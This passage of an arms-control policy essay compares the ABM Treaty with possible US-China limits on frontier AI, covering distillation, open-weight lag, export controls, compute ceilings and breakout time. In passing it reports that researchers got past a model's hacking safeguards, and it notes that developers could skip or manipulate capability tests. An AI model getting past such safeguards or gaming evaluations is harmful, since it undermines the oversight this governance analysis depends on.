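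Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is slower and transfers less. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

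Commercial efforts may be much larger. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy customer.

Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still takes chips. Sources disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. An American official told Reuters it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and outsiders do not have the training records that could settle the question.

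A thief gets a complete model without paying to train it, and a leak can have the same effect. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody posted them online about a week later. A clause like Article IX would not have prevented this, because it only bars states from transferring technology, and a state has not transferred anything when its companies lose their models to thieves or to distillation by a rival.

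Knowledge that spreads through staff and papers is hard to restrict for a different reason. Article IX covered blueprints drawn up specially for an ABM system, but knowledge about AI is rarely so specific. For example, a paper on faster training helps anyone who trains a model.

China has nevertheless begun to write export rules for this kind of knowledge. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines a draft from October 2026 that would require a licence to export the weights, source code, architecture or training methods of a leading model. The draft covers any model that meets one of three conditions:

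- training compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- at least 2 trillion weights
- "global leading capability", which can mean a place in the world's top ten on a single public measure

The draft exempts anything already public, so it gives companies a reason to publish their next models before the rule becomes final.

### How far published models trail

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how quickly the routes work together. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that model.

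"Not clearly better" is a generous standard for catching up. The index has a margin of error, so the researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When they instead required its best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

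The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI says its method may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

AISI measured hacking ability, which is closer to what the example ban on models that can break into networks would restrict. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and also had them attack simulated company networks. Attacking one of these networks from start to finish takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

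On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because there are fewer networks than tasks. The networks also lack active defenders. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

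That trend may not last. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen, and GLM-5.2 had not matched either model. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026), found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at writing attacks. In October Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* argues that the general gap is almost twice as long as public tests suggest, which would turn four months into nearly eight. Four months is therefore near the low end of the estimates.

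### What happens after a freeze

Suppose the United States and China agree on 1 January to freeze their leading closed models, but the agreement doesn't cover developers who publish weights. If published models continue to trail by four months, anyone, including countries that never signed, will be able to download a model at the frozen level by about 1 May, or by 1 July if the lag is six months. If open-weight developers continue past that level, the signatories will have to choose between falling behind and ending the freeze.

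The lag is more useful for estimating when outsiders would reach the frozen level than how fast they would pass it. It measures how quickly developers follow a leader whose models they can distil and whose methods they can copy, but once they catch up, they have nobody to copy. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

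The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so a freeze on every developer in both countries would stop the models that produce the four-month figure. The agreement in this example would not cover developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, and they would then be the ones catching up. They could further train Chinese models whose weights were already public, but they would lose the steady supply of new ones. The four-month lag is a poor guide to how long catching up would take them.

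They would also need chips, though perhaps not very many. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is almost the same amount of compute as for the example model in the discussion of chip counting, so 10,000 H100-class chips could train it in about seventeen days. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index, close to GPT-5's 150, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 less than six months earlier. Epoch AI's more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eleven times as much compute. Better training methods probably account for part of the difference.

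Limits on chips could therefore delay outsiders, but they would have to be tight. Controls that let a country assemble 10,000 chips but not 100,000 would prevent it from leading, though it might still be able to follow the countries that did.

### The case for a small agreement

So far, only a few developers make the most capable AI models. In Epoch AI's data, the top closed models of early 2026 all came from American companies. ChinaTalk reports that by 20 October 2026 no released Chinese model was estimated to have used 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵. The American and Chinese governments could therefore restrain every developer now at the front and almost all of those close behind. Only a few manufacturers supply the chips, so controls on that supply could also slow newcomers.

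American policy in late 2026 provides some evidence that access to chips matters. In November the Commerce Department began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expected to go from six months between major models to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. If a company releases a model every six months, its newest one is on average three months old. With a year between releases the average is six months, so Moonshot's average lag would grow by three months even if each new model were as close to the frontier on its release day as before. The effect would be smaller across a group of companies that released models at different times.

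The same report says that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. These claims come from anonymous sources, and the one about Moonshot is a forecast. Z.ai also partly made up for the delay by releasing GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as much larger ones. Analysts quoted in Lin Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (2026) think chips from the Chinese company Huawei may fill part of the gap by 2027.

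The chip supply chain involves few countries, but more than two, so a treaty between Washington and Beijing would need the cooperation of several governments that had not negotiated it. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would have to help enforce any limit on chips for third countries, and China would have to restrict Huawei's exports as well.

### American controls in 2026

The United States already tries to keep AI capabilities from spreading, but it acts alone and mainly against China. On 22 April a House committee advanced a bill on distillation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would require the government to assess distillation attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. The next day, in a memorandum, the White House accused organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models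 on an industrial scale. It also promised to help companies share information and detect the practice, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. Later that month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to the organisations it names. By mid-October the government had not listed any company for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Most of the practical resistance came from developers. Anthropic, for example, removed users' ability to edit the record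 of earlier exchanges, which had made it easier to extract the model's reasoning.

The November chip rule is more forceful. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to stop companies from avoiding existing export controls by renting computing power in third countries. It binds operators of data centres abroad as well as American suppliers. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), notes that the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had backed a bill to give it authority to regulate the practice.

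These measures show that a state can slow the spread of AI by restricting chips and access. But the American controls withhold technology from the country that would have to be the other party to a treaty, whereas under Article IX both parties accepted the same duty towards everyone else. Fudan University researchers in Shanghai regard the complaints about distillation as the start of another round of technology controls. China might demand an end to such controls in return for an agreement.

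### Governments sign, companies comply

The signatories of the ABM Treaty limited their own armed forces. An AI treaty would mostly limit companies, which have customers, shareholders and foreign staff, and can take a government to court.

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 is an example. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June that required a licence before any foreigner anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use the company's Mythos and Fable models. The letter followed reports that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released the newest versions only three days earlier.

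Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later the government exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on one of the models, Mythos 5. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal powers. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and for years it had advised companies that using software over a network was not an export.

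A government can therefore make an American company withdraw a model within days, faster than any dismantling under the ABM Treaty. It is less certain that the government can keep such an order in force. A treaty would need a supporting law that gave officials clear authority over training, weights and access. The order also worked because Anthropic controlled the only lawful copies, and the company could not have withdrawn a model whose weights it had published. The White House's voluntary safety reviews do not yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026).

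Companies can also move to another country. Manus, a start-up founded in China, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The Chinese government reviewed the sale and had it reversed, and its draft export rules would require a licence for similar deals. States with less power over their companies might fail to prevent such a move.

Long negotiations would give companies time to train or publish models before the limits took effect. In 1972 the two governments handled the equivalent problem by agreeing not to do anything the treaty would forbid while it awaited ratification. Each could keep that promise by giving orders to its own armed forces. For AI, governments would need temporary rules for companies as soon as talks became serious. China's draft comes with a similar temporary rule, which requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies while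 officials consider the final text.

### Whether the transfer ban and the two-party form work for AI

Article IX's ban on transfer could be applied to AI indirectly, by forbidding parties to supply countries outside an agreement with large numbers of chips or the use of them. Governments can also forbid companies to publish or export the weights of particular models. That would block the fastest way to transfer a capability, but a rival could not verify that nobody had secretly passed on a copy. A ban on transfer cannot contain weights that are already public or general knowledge about training. It also does not prevent theft, or distillation through accounts that hide their owners.

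The ABM Treaty needed only two signatories for its thirty years. An agreement between the United States and China could likewise restrain today's leading AI models, provided that it bound every developer in both countries, including those that publish weights. Without limits on other countries' chips, it would work only temporarily, perhaps for just months if those countries learned to follow as quickly as Chinese developers have.

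## Fixed designs, and continuous improvement

An agreement that bound every leading developer would still have to keep up with technical change. The ABM Treaty had no end date, and its negotiators knew that engineers would go on improving missile defences. They allowed some improvements, banned others in advance and left the rest for later talks.

### What the treaty allowed and what it banned

Article VII let both countries modernise and replace their ABM systems within the treaty's other limits. The Soviet Union rebuilt its system around Moscow over about twelve years. Allowing this carried little risk because the caps limited what better engineering could achieve. After the 1974 protocol, each country could have up to 100 launchers, each with one interceptor carrying one warhead. If every Soviet interceptor had hit its target, the system would have stopped 100 of the roughly 5,900 warheads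 the United States had in 1972, or less than 2 per cent.

Article V dealt with improvements that could have escaped those bounds by forbidding both countries to develop, test or deploy ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* record that the Americans took this to rule out any launcher or radar that was not permanently fixed, and that the Soviet delegation agreed in April 1972. Mobile systems would have been the quickest to expand, because a country could build truck-mounted launchers in advance and send them out with little site preparation. Weapons in orbit would have covered the whole country from the start.

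Article V also banned multiple launch and rapid reloading, and Agreed Statement E banned interceptors with several warheads. All these bans began at the development stage, so they applied before either side had anything to deploy.

The treaty did not restrict research, because neither side could have verified a limit on it. It did not define where research ended and development began, but Gerard Smith told the Senate in 1972 that the ban started with field testing of a prototype or "breadboard model" (a rough working version). At that point, equipment left the laboratory and the other side had a chance of seeing it.

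Agreed Statement D covered inventions nobody could yet describe. If either side created ABM systems "based on other physical principles" that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, the two would discuss specific limits and agree on them by amending the treaty. The Department of State explained to Nixon that neither side could deploy such a system until then, because Article III permitted only interceptors, launchers and radars. Devices that only assisted these components, known as adjuncts, were allowed. For example, a country could deploy an infrared sensor that helped a radar find its targets, but not one that could replace the radar.

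### The dispute of 1985

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers and particle beams, some of them in orbit. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) that the treaty was no obstacle. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the treaty approved the testing and development of systems using new physical concepts and ruled out only their deployment.

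People called this the broad reading, and the older view the narrow one. They disagreed about the last row of this table.

| Kind of ABM system | Development and testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 technology, fixed on land | Allowed at test ranges | Allowed within the caps |
| 1972 technology, mobile or in space | Banned | Banned |
| New principles, fixed on land | Allowed at test ranges | Banned until the parties agree on limits |
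| New principles, mobile or in space | Narrow reading: banned. Broad reading: allowed | Narrow reading: banned. Broad reading: banned until the parties agree on limits |

The case for the broad reading began with Article II, which lists interceptors, launchers and radars. If "ABM system" meant only those, Article V's ban on space-based systems did not apply to lasers. The only rule on lasers would then be Agreed Statement D, which refers to systems the parties might create. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that dictionaries define "create" to include designing and producing.

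*ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) adds two arguments from the treaty's text. If Article II covered future technology, Article III already banned its deployment and Agreed Statement D was superfluous. Article V's ban on rapid reloading makes no sense for a laser, which can fire continuously, so the drafters must have had only missiles in mind.

Defenders of the narrow reading had an answer to each point. Article II defines ABM systems by their function, and the word "currently" makes its list of components illustrative. Agreed Statement D uses Article V's term, "ABM systems", for the future inventions. The negotiators also settled Statement D before they finished Article III, so it was not superfluous at the time. As for "create", the parties could create fixed, land-based lasers without breaching the ban on mobile ones. The United States had a secret programme on fixed, land-based lasers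 in 1972, and Nixon had told his delegation to protect the right to test them. The point about reloading shows only that one paragraph of Article V does not suit lasers, which is no reason to exempt them from the paragraph on basing.

The narrow reading is the stronger one, and almost all the American negotiators supported it. The exception was Paul Nitze, by then Reagan's special adviser on arms control. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, a memorandum he sent McFarlane the day after the broadcast, Nitze called the legal question "ambiguous" and advised against expanding SDI beyond its existing plans. The planned five-year, $26 billion programme was consistent with the narrow reading anyway.

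He also saw that the new reading could backfire, because the United States would be reading Agreed Statement D in isolation, as the Soviet Union had read the exemption for space-tracking radars to defend its radar at Krasnoyarsk. The American complaint about that radar depended on interpreting the exemption in light of the whole treaty.

In September 1971, the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov accepted that the basing ban covered "any type of present or future components". But Nitze later objected that the phrase might cover only future versions of missiles and radars.

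According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*, the Soviet Union called the American plans a violation, Smith said that the new interpretation would gut the treaty, and many European allies opposed it. Secretary of State George Shultz promised within weeks to follow the narrow reading in practice, but maintained that the broad one was justified. From 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading. The dispute still delayed an agreement on strategic missiles, because until September 1989 the Soviet Union would not complete one without settling what the ABM Treaty meant.

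### What counts as a component

Early in 1987 Nitze discussed the treaty with John Rhinelander, who had been the delegation's legal adviser and defended the narrow reading. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that they agreed the argument about readings was not the central one. The harder problem was how to tell when a new device had become a component. The treaty set no power level separating a laboratory laser from a weapon that could destroy a missile from orbit. FAS made the same complaint that year, finding that the treaty needed periodic updating and gave inadequate guidance on which devices could substitute for a component.

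Nitze described a solution he had discussed with the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov. The two sides would list the new technologies, such as continuous lasers, pulsed lasers and particle beams, and set a capability threshold for each. Testing below the threshold would be unrestricted, and above it the parties would agree on what counted as a test in an ABM mode. Sensors would not be limited unless a test combined them with a weapon. Nitze compared the thresholds to the treaty's limit on radar potential.

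The two governments never agreed on such a list, but the idea is close to a compute threshold for AI. Unlike a compute threshold, a threshold for laser power would mark roughly the same danger even as the technology improved, because the power needed to damage a missile at a given distance depends on physics and on how the missile is built. A more efficient laser would still need to reach that power, though it would use less electricity to do so.

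The bans in Article V held until the United States wanted to do what they forbade. In July 2001, according to NTI's *ABM Treaty*, a Pentagon review group warned that planned work, including the use of ship-based radars to track long-range targets, could break the treaty. Officials said they would postpone or change tests to avoid a violation, but in December the United States announced its withdrawal, partly to be free to run such tests.

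### Why slow improvement helped the treaty

Missile defence advanced in generations that took many years. American engineers were working on an interceptor called Nike-Zeus in 1958, and the United States finished the Safeguard complex in North Dakota in 1975. Each generation needed new missiles, new radars and flight tests that the other side could watch.

Breakout time, the time between the start of a violation and a usable forbidden capability, was correspondingly long. In 1988 the Pentagon's SDI office estimated that if the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty immediately, it could not build a nationwide defence with thousands of interceptors until after 2000. The United States could respond much sooner because it already had decoys and clouds of fine wire to confuse radars. A defence official testified in 1987 that a small number of missiles carrying these could get through Moscow's defences.

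A long breakout time makes other weaknesses in an agreement tolerable. The parties can argue for a year over an ambiguous radar without much risk if a finished defence is a decade away. They can also leave future technologies to later talks, since those talks will probably start before the technologies are ready.

### How AI improves under a ceiling

A limit on training compute restricts only one source of AI progress. Developers can still find better algorithms, including better ways to design the model, choose training data and adjust the weights. They can also spend more compute on inference or give a finished model better tools, as in the automated-hacking example. Scher and Thiergart count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verifying an AI agreement, and they expect that governments may later have to shift their attention from the initial training run to later training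 and inference.

Inference has become more important because of reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The finished model can then use extra computing time to give better answers.

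The amounts involved are small beside a training run. Take the example model with 100 billion weights, which needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token. If it writes 100,000 tokens of working on a problem and makes a thousand separate attempts, it uses

2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁵ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

That is 100,000 times as much compute as a single 1,000-token answer takes, but only one part in 300,000 of the compute used to train the model. A limit on training compute would not cover it. The developer can also keep the successful attempts and train the next model on them. Part of the compute used to produce the new model is then inference by the old one, and a rule would have to specify whether that compute counts.

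GPT-5 is the clearest example of progress without a larger training run. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. OpenAI seems to have started with a smaller base model and put more effort into the later stages of training. Epoch AI did not expect compute use to stay lower, since those later stages can also come to require a lot of it. But if its estimate is right, a limit on training compute set between the two models would have banned GPT-4.5 while allowing GPT-5.

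### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that this compute falls by a factor of about 3 each year. Epoch AI later estimated a factor of about 6, and Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the survey of verification mechanisms, estimated 16 to 60.

The estimates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. The lowest is based on how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The estimate of 6 is based on scores on many tests, which also reflect improvements in the later stages of training. A model can become much better at solving mathematical problems without becoming any better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article.

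Scher tracked the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least compute. This method picks out the most efficient developers, whereas other methods estimate a general trend. His two figures differ by almost a factor of four solely because they use different indexes of capability.

High figures for catching up should also be discounted somewhat. A developer that distils a large model benefits from that model's training, but the estimate counts only the compute used to train the small one. Developers may also tune small models to do well on popular tests, and outsiders must guess the training compute of many commercial models. The figures of 16 and 60 are therefore better evidence of how little compute followers need to reach a known level than of how fast the leaders advance.

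Both speeds affect how well a ceiling works. More developers can reproduce a dangerous model if they catch up quickly, and the faster the best developers improve, the further they can go without exceeding the ceiling.

### The erosion of a fixed threshold

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and an agreement bans runs of that size. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will be 10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years. The table shows the result after two years, using the same H100-class chips as before, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

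| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after two years | Chips for a 90-day run | Rental cost | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | $139 million | 9½ months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,600 | $15 million | 32 days |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 900 | $3.9 million | 8 days |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 125 | $540,000 | 27 hours |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 9 | $39,000 | 2 hours |

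The costs exclude staff, data and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run. The shortest times are also unrealistic, because training loses efficiency when it is split among too many chips. Still, more groups can afford the capability as its cost falls. At $139 million, governments and large companies can afford it. At $15 million, a well-funded start-up could too, and at $540,000, so could a university department or a criminal group. All of these runs would be legal, because they would be below the ceiling.

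Even at the slowest rate, outside monitoring would stop working. After two years, the run that needed a 45-megawatt site would need one of about 5 megawatts, which is in the size range where the satellite classifier missed data centres.

Setting the ceiling well below the compute a dangerous capability requires delays that capability for a while. If the capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP and the ceiling is 10²⁶, a legal training run can reach it once efficiency has improved tenfold. That takes about 25 months if efficiency improves by a factor of 3 each year, 15 months at a factor of 6, 10 months at a factor of 16 and 7 months at a factor of 60.

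These rates come from years when developers could experiment freely and investors gave them more money every year. Some improvements can be found only in large experiments, so a ceiling might slow algorithmic progress as well as training. But companies that could no longer grow by using more compute would have more reason to work on efficiency. Nobody has observed which effect is stronger, because no country has yet imposed a ceiling on the leading developers. A cautious negotiator would plan for at least the factor of 3.

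### Breakout time for AI

The last column of the table is also an estimate of breakout time for a state that has 10,000 chips and decides to break the rule. The 9½ months in the first row would give inspectors a fair chance to notice and governments some time to respond. Eight days would leave governments almost no time to respond.

A state that already has the chips could break out without building anything that would warn its rivals, whereas a Soviet breakout would have started with years of work on radars.

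The breakout time could also shrink without outsiders noticing. A state could test better methods in small, legal experiments for several years, keep the results secret, and then apply them all in one large run. A rival that calculated the breakout time from published methods would overestimate it. A state could also prepare secretly for an ABM breakout, for example by stockpiling interceptors, but it could not cut the time needed to build a large radar from years to days.

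The other side's possible responses are also weaker with AI. Decoys were a cheap answer to missile defence and were ready in advance. There is no equally cheap way to cancel the advantage of a state that has trained a much more capable model, although better network defences would help against automated hacking. An agreement on AI would therefore have to keep breakout time long by limiting chips, because limits on training runs alone cannot do it. Baker proposes a limited early inspection system that governments could quickly expand. This would help with the response, but only if the system was already running when the breakout began.

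### Lowering the ceiling on a schedule

The simplest remedy is a ceiling that falls each year as fast as efficiency improves. Negotiators would agree on the formula once and not have to reopen the treaty each time efficiency improved.

Negotiators would have to choose a rate, however, and the estimates range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. Over five years, the interval between the ABM Treaty's reviews, a yearly factor of 3 lowers the ceiling 243-fold, from 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²³ FLOP. A factor of 16 lowers it about a million-fold, to 10²⁰. A single H100-class chip can do that much work in under three days, so the rule would cover routine student projects. If negotiators chose 3 and the true rate was 6, the effective compute of legal models would double every year, growing 32-fold in five years.

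A compute ceiling also becomes harder to verify as it falls, because inspectors have to find ever smaller clusters. It gives companies a continuing grievance too, because runs that were legal one year become illegal the next. The European Union can adjust the compute threshold in its AI Act through its own institutions, but two rival governments would have to agree on each correction to the schedule, and the one whose companies were better at using small amounts of compute would have a reason to refuse.

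### Tying the ceiling to measured capability

A second approach would replace the forecast with measurement. The parties would choose a set of tests, identify the smallest training run that produced a model able to pass them, and keep the ceiling safely below that size. If efficiency improved sixfold in a year, the ceiling would fall to a sixth of its previous level.

However, the measurement comes too late, because the parties learn that a smaller training run is enough only after somebody has trained such a model, perhaps legally. If the developer has published the weights, lowering the ceiling cannot withdraw them. The method also relies on capability tests, which developers can skip or manipulate. A developer that found a much more efficient training method would have a strong reason to hide it, because disclosing it would tighten the limit on everyone, including itself.

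Measurement would work better as a check on a schedule. The ceiling could fall by a factor of 3 a year, with an extra cut whenever tests of a model showed that the schedule was too slow. Honest developers would supply most of the evidence, and the schedule would keep applying if they stopped. The parties would still have to agree on who ran the tests.

### Limiting research and inference

Since better algorithms cause the erosion, an agreement could restrict research into them, as MIRI's draft does. The ABM negotiators could not verify limits on research, so their bans began at field testing.

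AI has no equivalent of field testing. A researcher with an idea for a more efficient training method tries it on a small model, often within a day and on a few chips, in the same building as the research. If it works, scaling it up to a large run mostly takes money. Inspectors could use limits on compute to monitor large experiments, but would depend on interviews and whistleblowers for small ones. The rule would also restrict much ordinary commercial work, since every company that runs AI wants to use fewer chips.

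A narrower ban, on AI systems doing AI research without people, would be easier to define. A laboratory that replaced most of its researchers with thousands of running models would use a lot of chips, and former employees might talk about it. But the boundary between a tool that helps researchers and a system that replaces them is at least as vague as the one between an adjunct and a component.

Limits on inference have a similar coverage problem. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring inference requires knowing about every running copy of a model. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights in a particular data centre, where inspectors could closely watch operations. This could work for a few of the most capable closed models. It would not cover open-weight models, and once the efficient methods are widely known, other developers can train an equivalent model elsewhere.

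### Banning a class before it exists

Article V is the most attractive precedent for AI, because states usually find it easier to give up a weapon they do not have. In 1972 neither country had a space-based missile defence, so neither had to close a programme or surrender equipment. The ban on superintelligence that MIRI proposes would have the same advantage.

The classes in Article V had simple boundaries, though, based on physical facts such as whether a launcher stood on a permanent foundation or a satellite was in orbit. The parties ran into trouble where the boundary depended on capability, as with the question of when a laser became a component. A boundary for superintelligence would also depend on capability. Superintelligence has no fixed place or shape, researchers do not agree on how to measure it, and a developer might not know that it had crossed the line until after training.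 The two governments spent years disputing the meaning of "currently", and they would find much more to dispute in a definition of superintelligence.

A class ban for AI needs a boundary that an inspector can see. States could forbid factories to make leading AI chips without agreed security features, once such features exist. They could also forbid new data centres whose internal connections exceed a set speed, unless the owners admit inspectors. Both rules would restrict hardware that makes limits on AI harder to enforce, rather than ban a level of capability. States would have to act before companies had installed millions of the restricted chips, just as the ban on MIRV tests that Smith wanted had to come before the tests.

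Bans on whole classes can therefore be applied to AI by proxy when the class is defined by a physical feature, such as a kind of chip, but they fail when it is defined by a level of capability. One objection to using a proxy is that developers can still get more out of the chips they already have.

### A clause for unknown technology

Governments could copy Agreed Statement D almost word for word, replacing missile components with methods of producing AI capabilities. The new text would require them to discuss any method that could substitute for large training runs, and to keep it out of use until they agreed on limits.

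This would fail for algorithms. The clause gave the two countries a veto over deployments, which they could see coming for years. A new training method can be in use throughout a company before a rival government has heard of it, and there may be no physical sign of the change. The method's owner would also have to decide whether it was a substitute for a large training run or an adjunct to one, a question the ABM Treaty left open for lasers.

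The clause is a better fit for new kinds of hardware. A chip based on a different principle takes years to design and needs a factory, so governments would have time to agree on how to count it before it spread. The clause can therefore apply to chips, as a proxy for AI capabilities, provided that it specifies what happens if the talks fail. Under Agreed Statement D, neither side could deploy the new system without an amendment. An AI agreement could likewise forbid the mass production of any new type of AI chip until the parties had agreed how much it counted towards the cap.

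## Whether both sides have a reason to hold back

The mechanisms discussed so far help governments check a limit and keep it up to date, but they do not give governments a reason to accept one. In 1972 both superpowers had reasons to limit missile defence. The best-known reason was that a defence could make nuclear war more likely.

### Why a defence could encourage an attack

Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 nuclear warheads, and A also has 100 interceptors. Each interceptor can engage one warhead and has a 0.7 chance of stopping it, so together they stop about 70 warheads. How much this helps A depends on who attacks first.

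| Situation | Warheads B can fire at A | Stopped | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strikes first and destroys 900 of B's warheads | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| B's force is intact | 1,000 | 70 | 930 |

If B attacks with its whole force, the interceptors make almost no difference, because 930 warheads would destroy A as surely as 1,000. If A strikes first, they stop 70 per cent of B's retaliation. The defence is therefore far more useful to a country that starts a war than to one that is attacked. B's leaders can work this out too, so in a crisis they would have a reason to fire before A destroyed their missiles. A's leaders, expecting this, would have a reason to strike first.

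Thirty warheads would still be a catastrophe for A, but B would have to plan for the defence to grow. With 200 interceptors, A could fire two at each of the 100 surviving warheads, and only about nine would get through (100 × 0.3²). B's obvious response is to build more missiles. For 100 warheads to get past A's 100 interceptors, 170 must survive the first strike. If that strike can still destroy nine-tenths of B's force, B needs 1,700 in total. A hundred interceptors would have led B to build 700 more warheads, and A might then want more as well.

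These calculations depend on the 0.7 figure, which nobody could test against a real attack. If each of the 100 surviving warheads travelled with four decoys that A's radars could not distinguish from the warhead, A would have to spread its 100 interceptors over 500 objects and would stop about 14 warheads instead of 70. Such doubts gave a government a reason not to spend money on a defence, but they did less to reassure its rival, whose planners had to allow for the possibility that the defence would work well.

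*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes a stability case for arms control. Supporters of this case judge a weapon by how much it encourages a first strike, so they regard an effective missile defence as an offensive weapon. Critics reply that governments often cannot tell which of a rival's weapons are stabilising, or do not choose their own weapons on that basis.

### What each American faction wanted

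Maurer describes two other purposes of arms control. People who seek disarmament blame wars on arms industries and the attitudes those industries promote, and value a treaty as a step towards dismantling both. People who seek advantage blame wars on aggressive states, and want treaties that leave peaceful states stronger than aggressive ones. The ABM Treaty came to serve all three purposes.

Lyndon Johnson's government first proposed limits on missile defence in the mid-1960s. Johnson was already paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes, and wanted to avoid an expensive ABM race. But he feared that conservatives would punish him if the United States held back alone, so he looked for an agreement that would also bind the Soviet Union.

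Nixon's officials disagreed about whether to hold back on missile defence. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would produce a far better defence than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed a Safeguard system with a dozen sites. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith wanted to freeze ABM construction because they thought it would upset the strategic balance. Henry Kissinger took a position between them, telling Nixon that an agreement could fix the strategic relationship in a way that "preserves 'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

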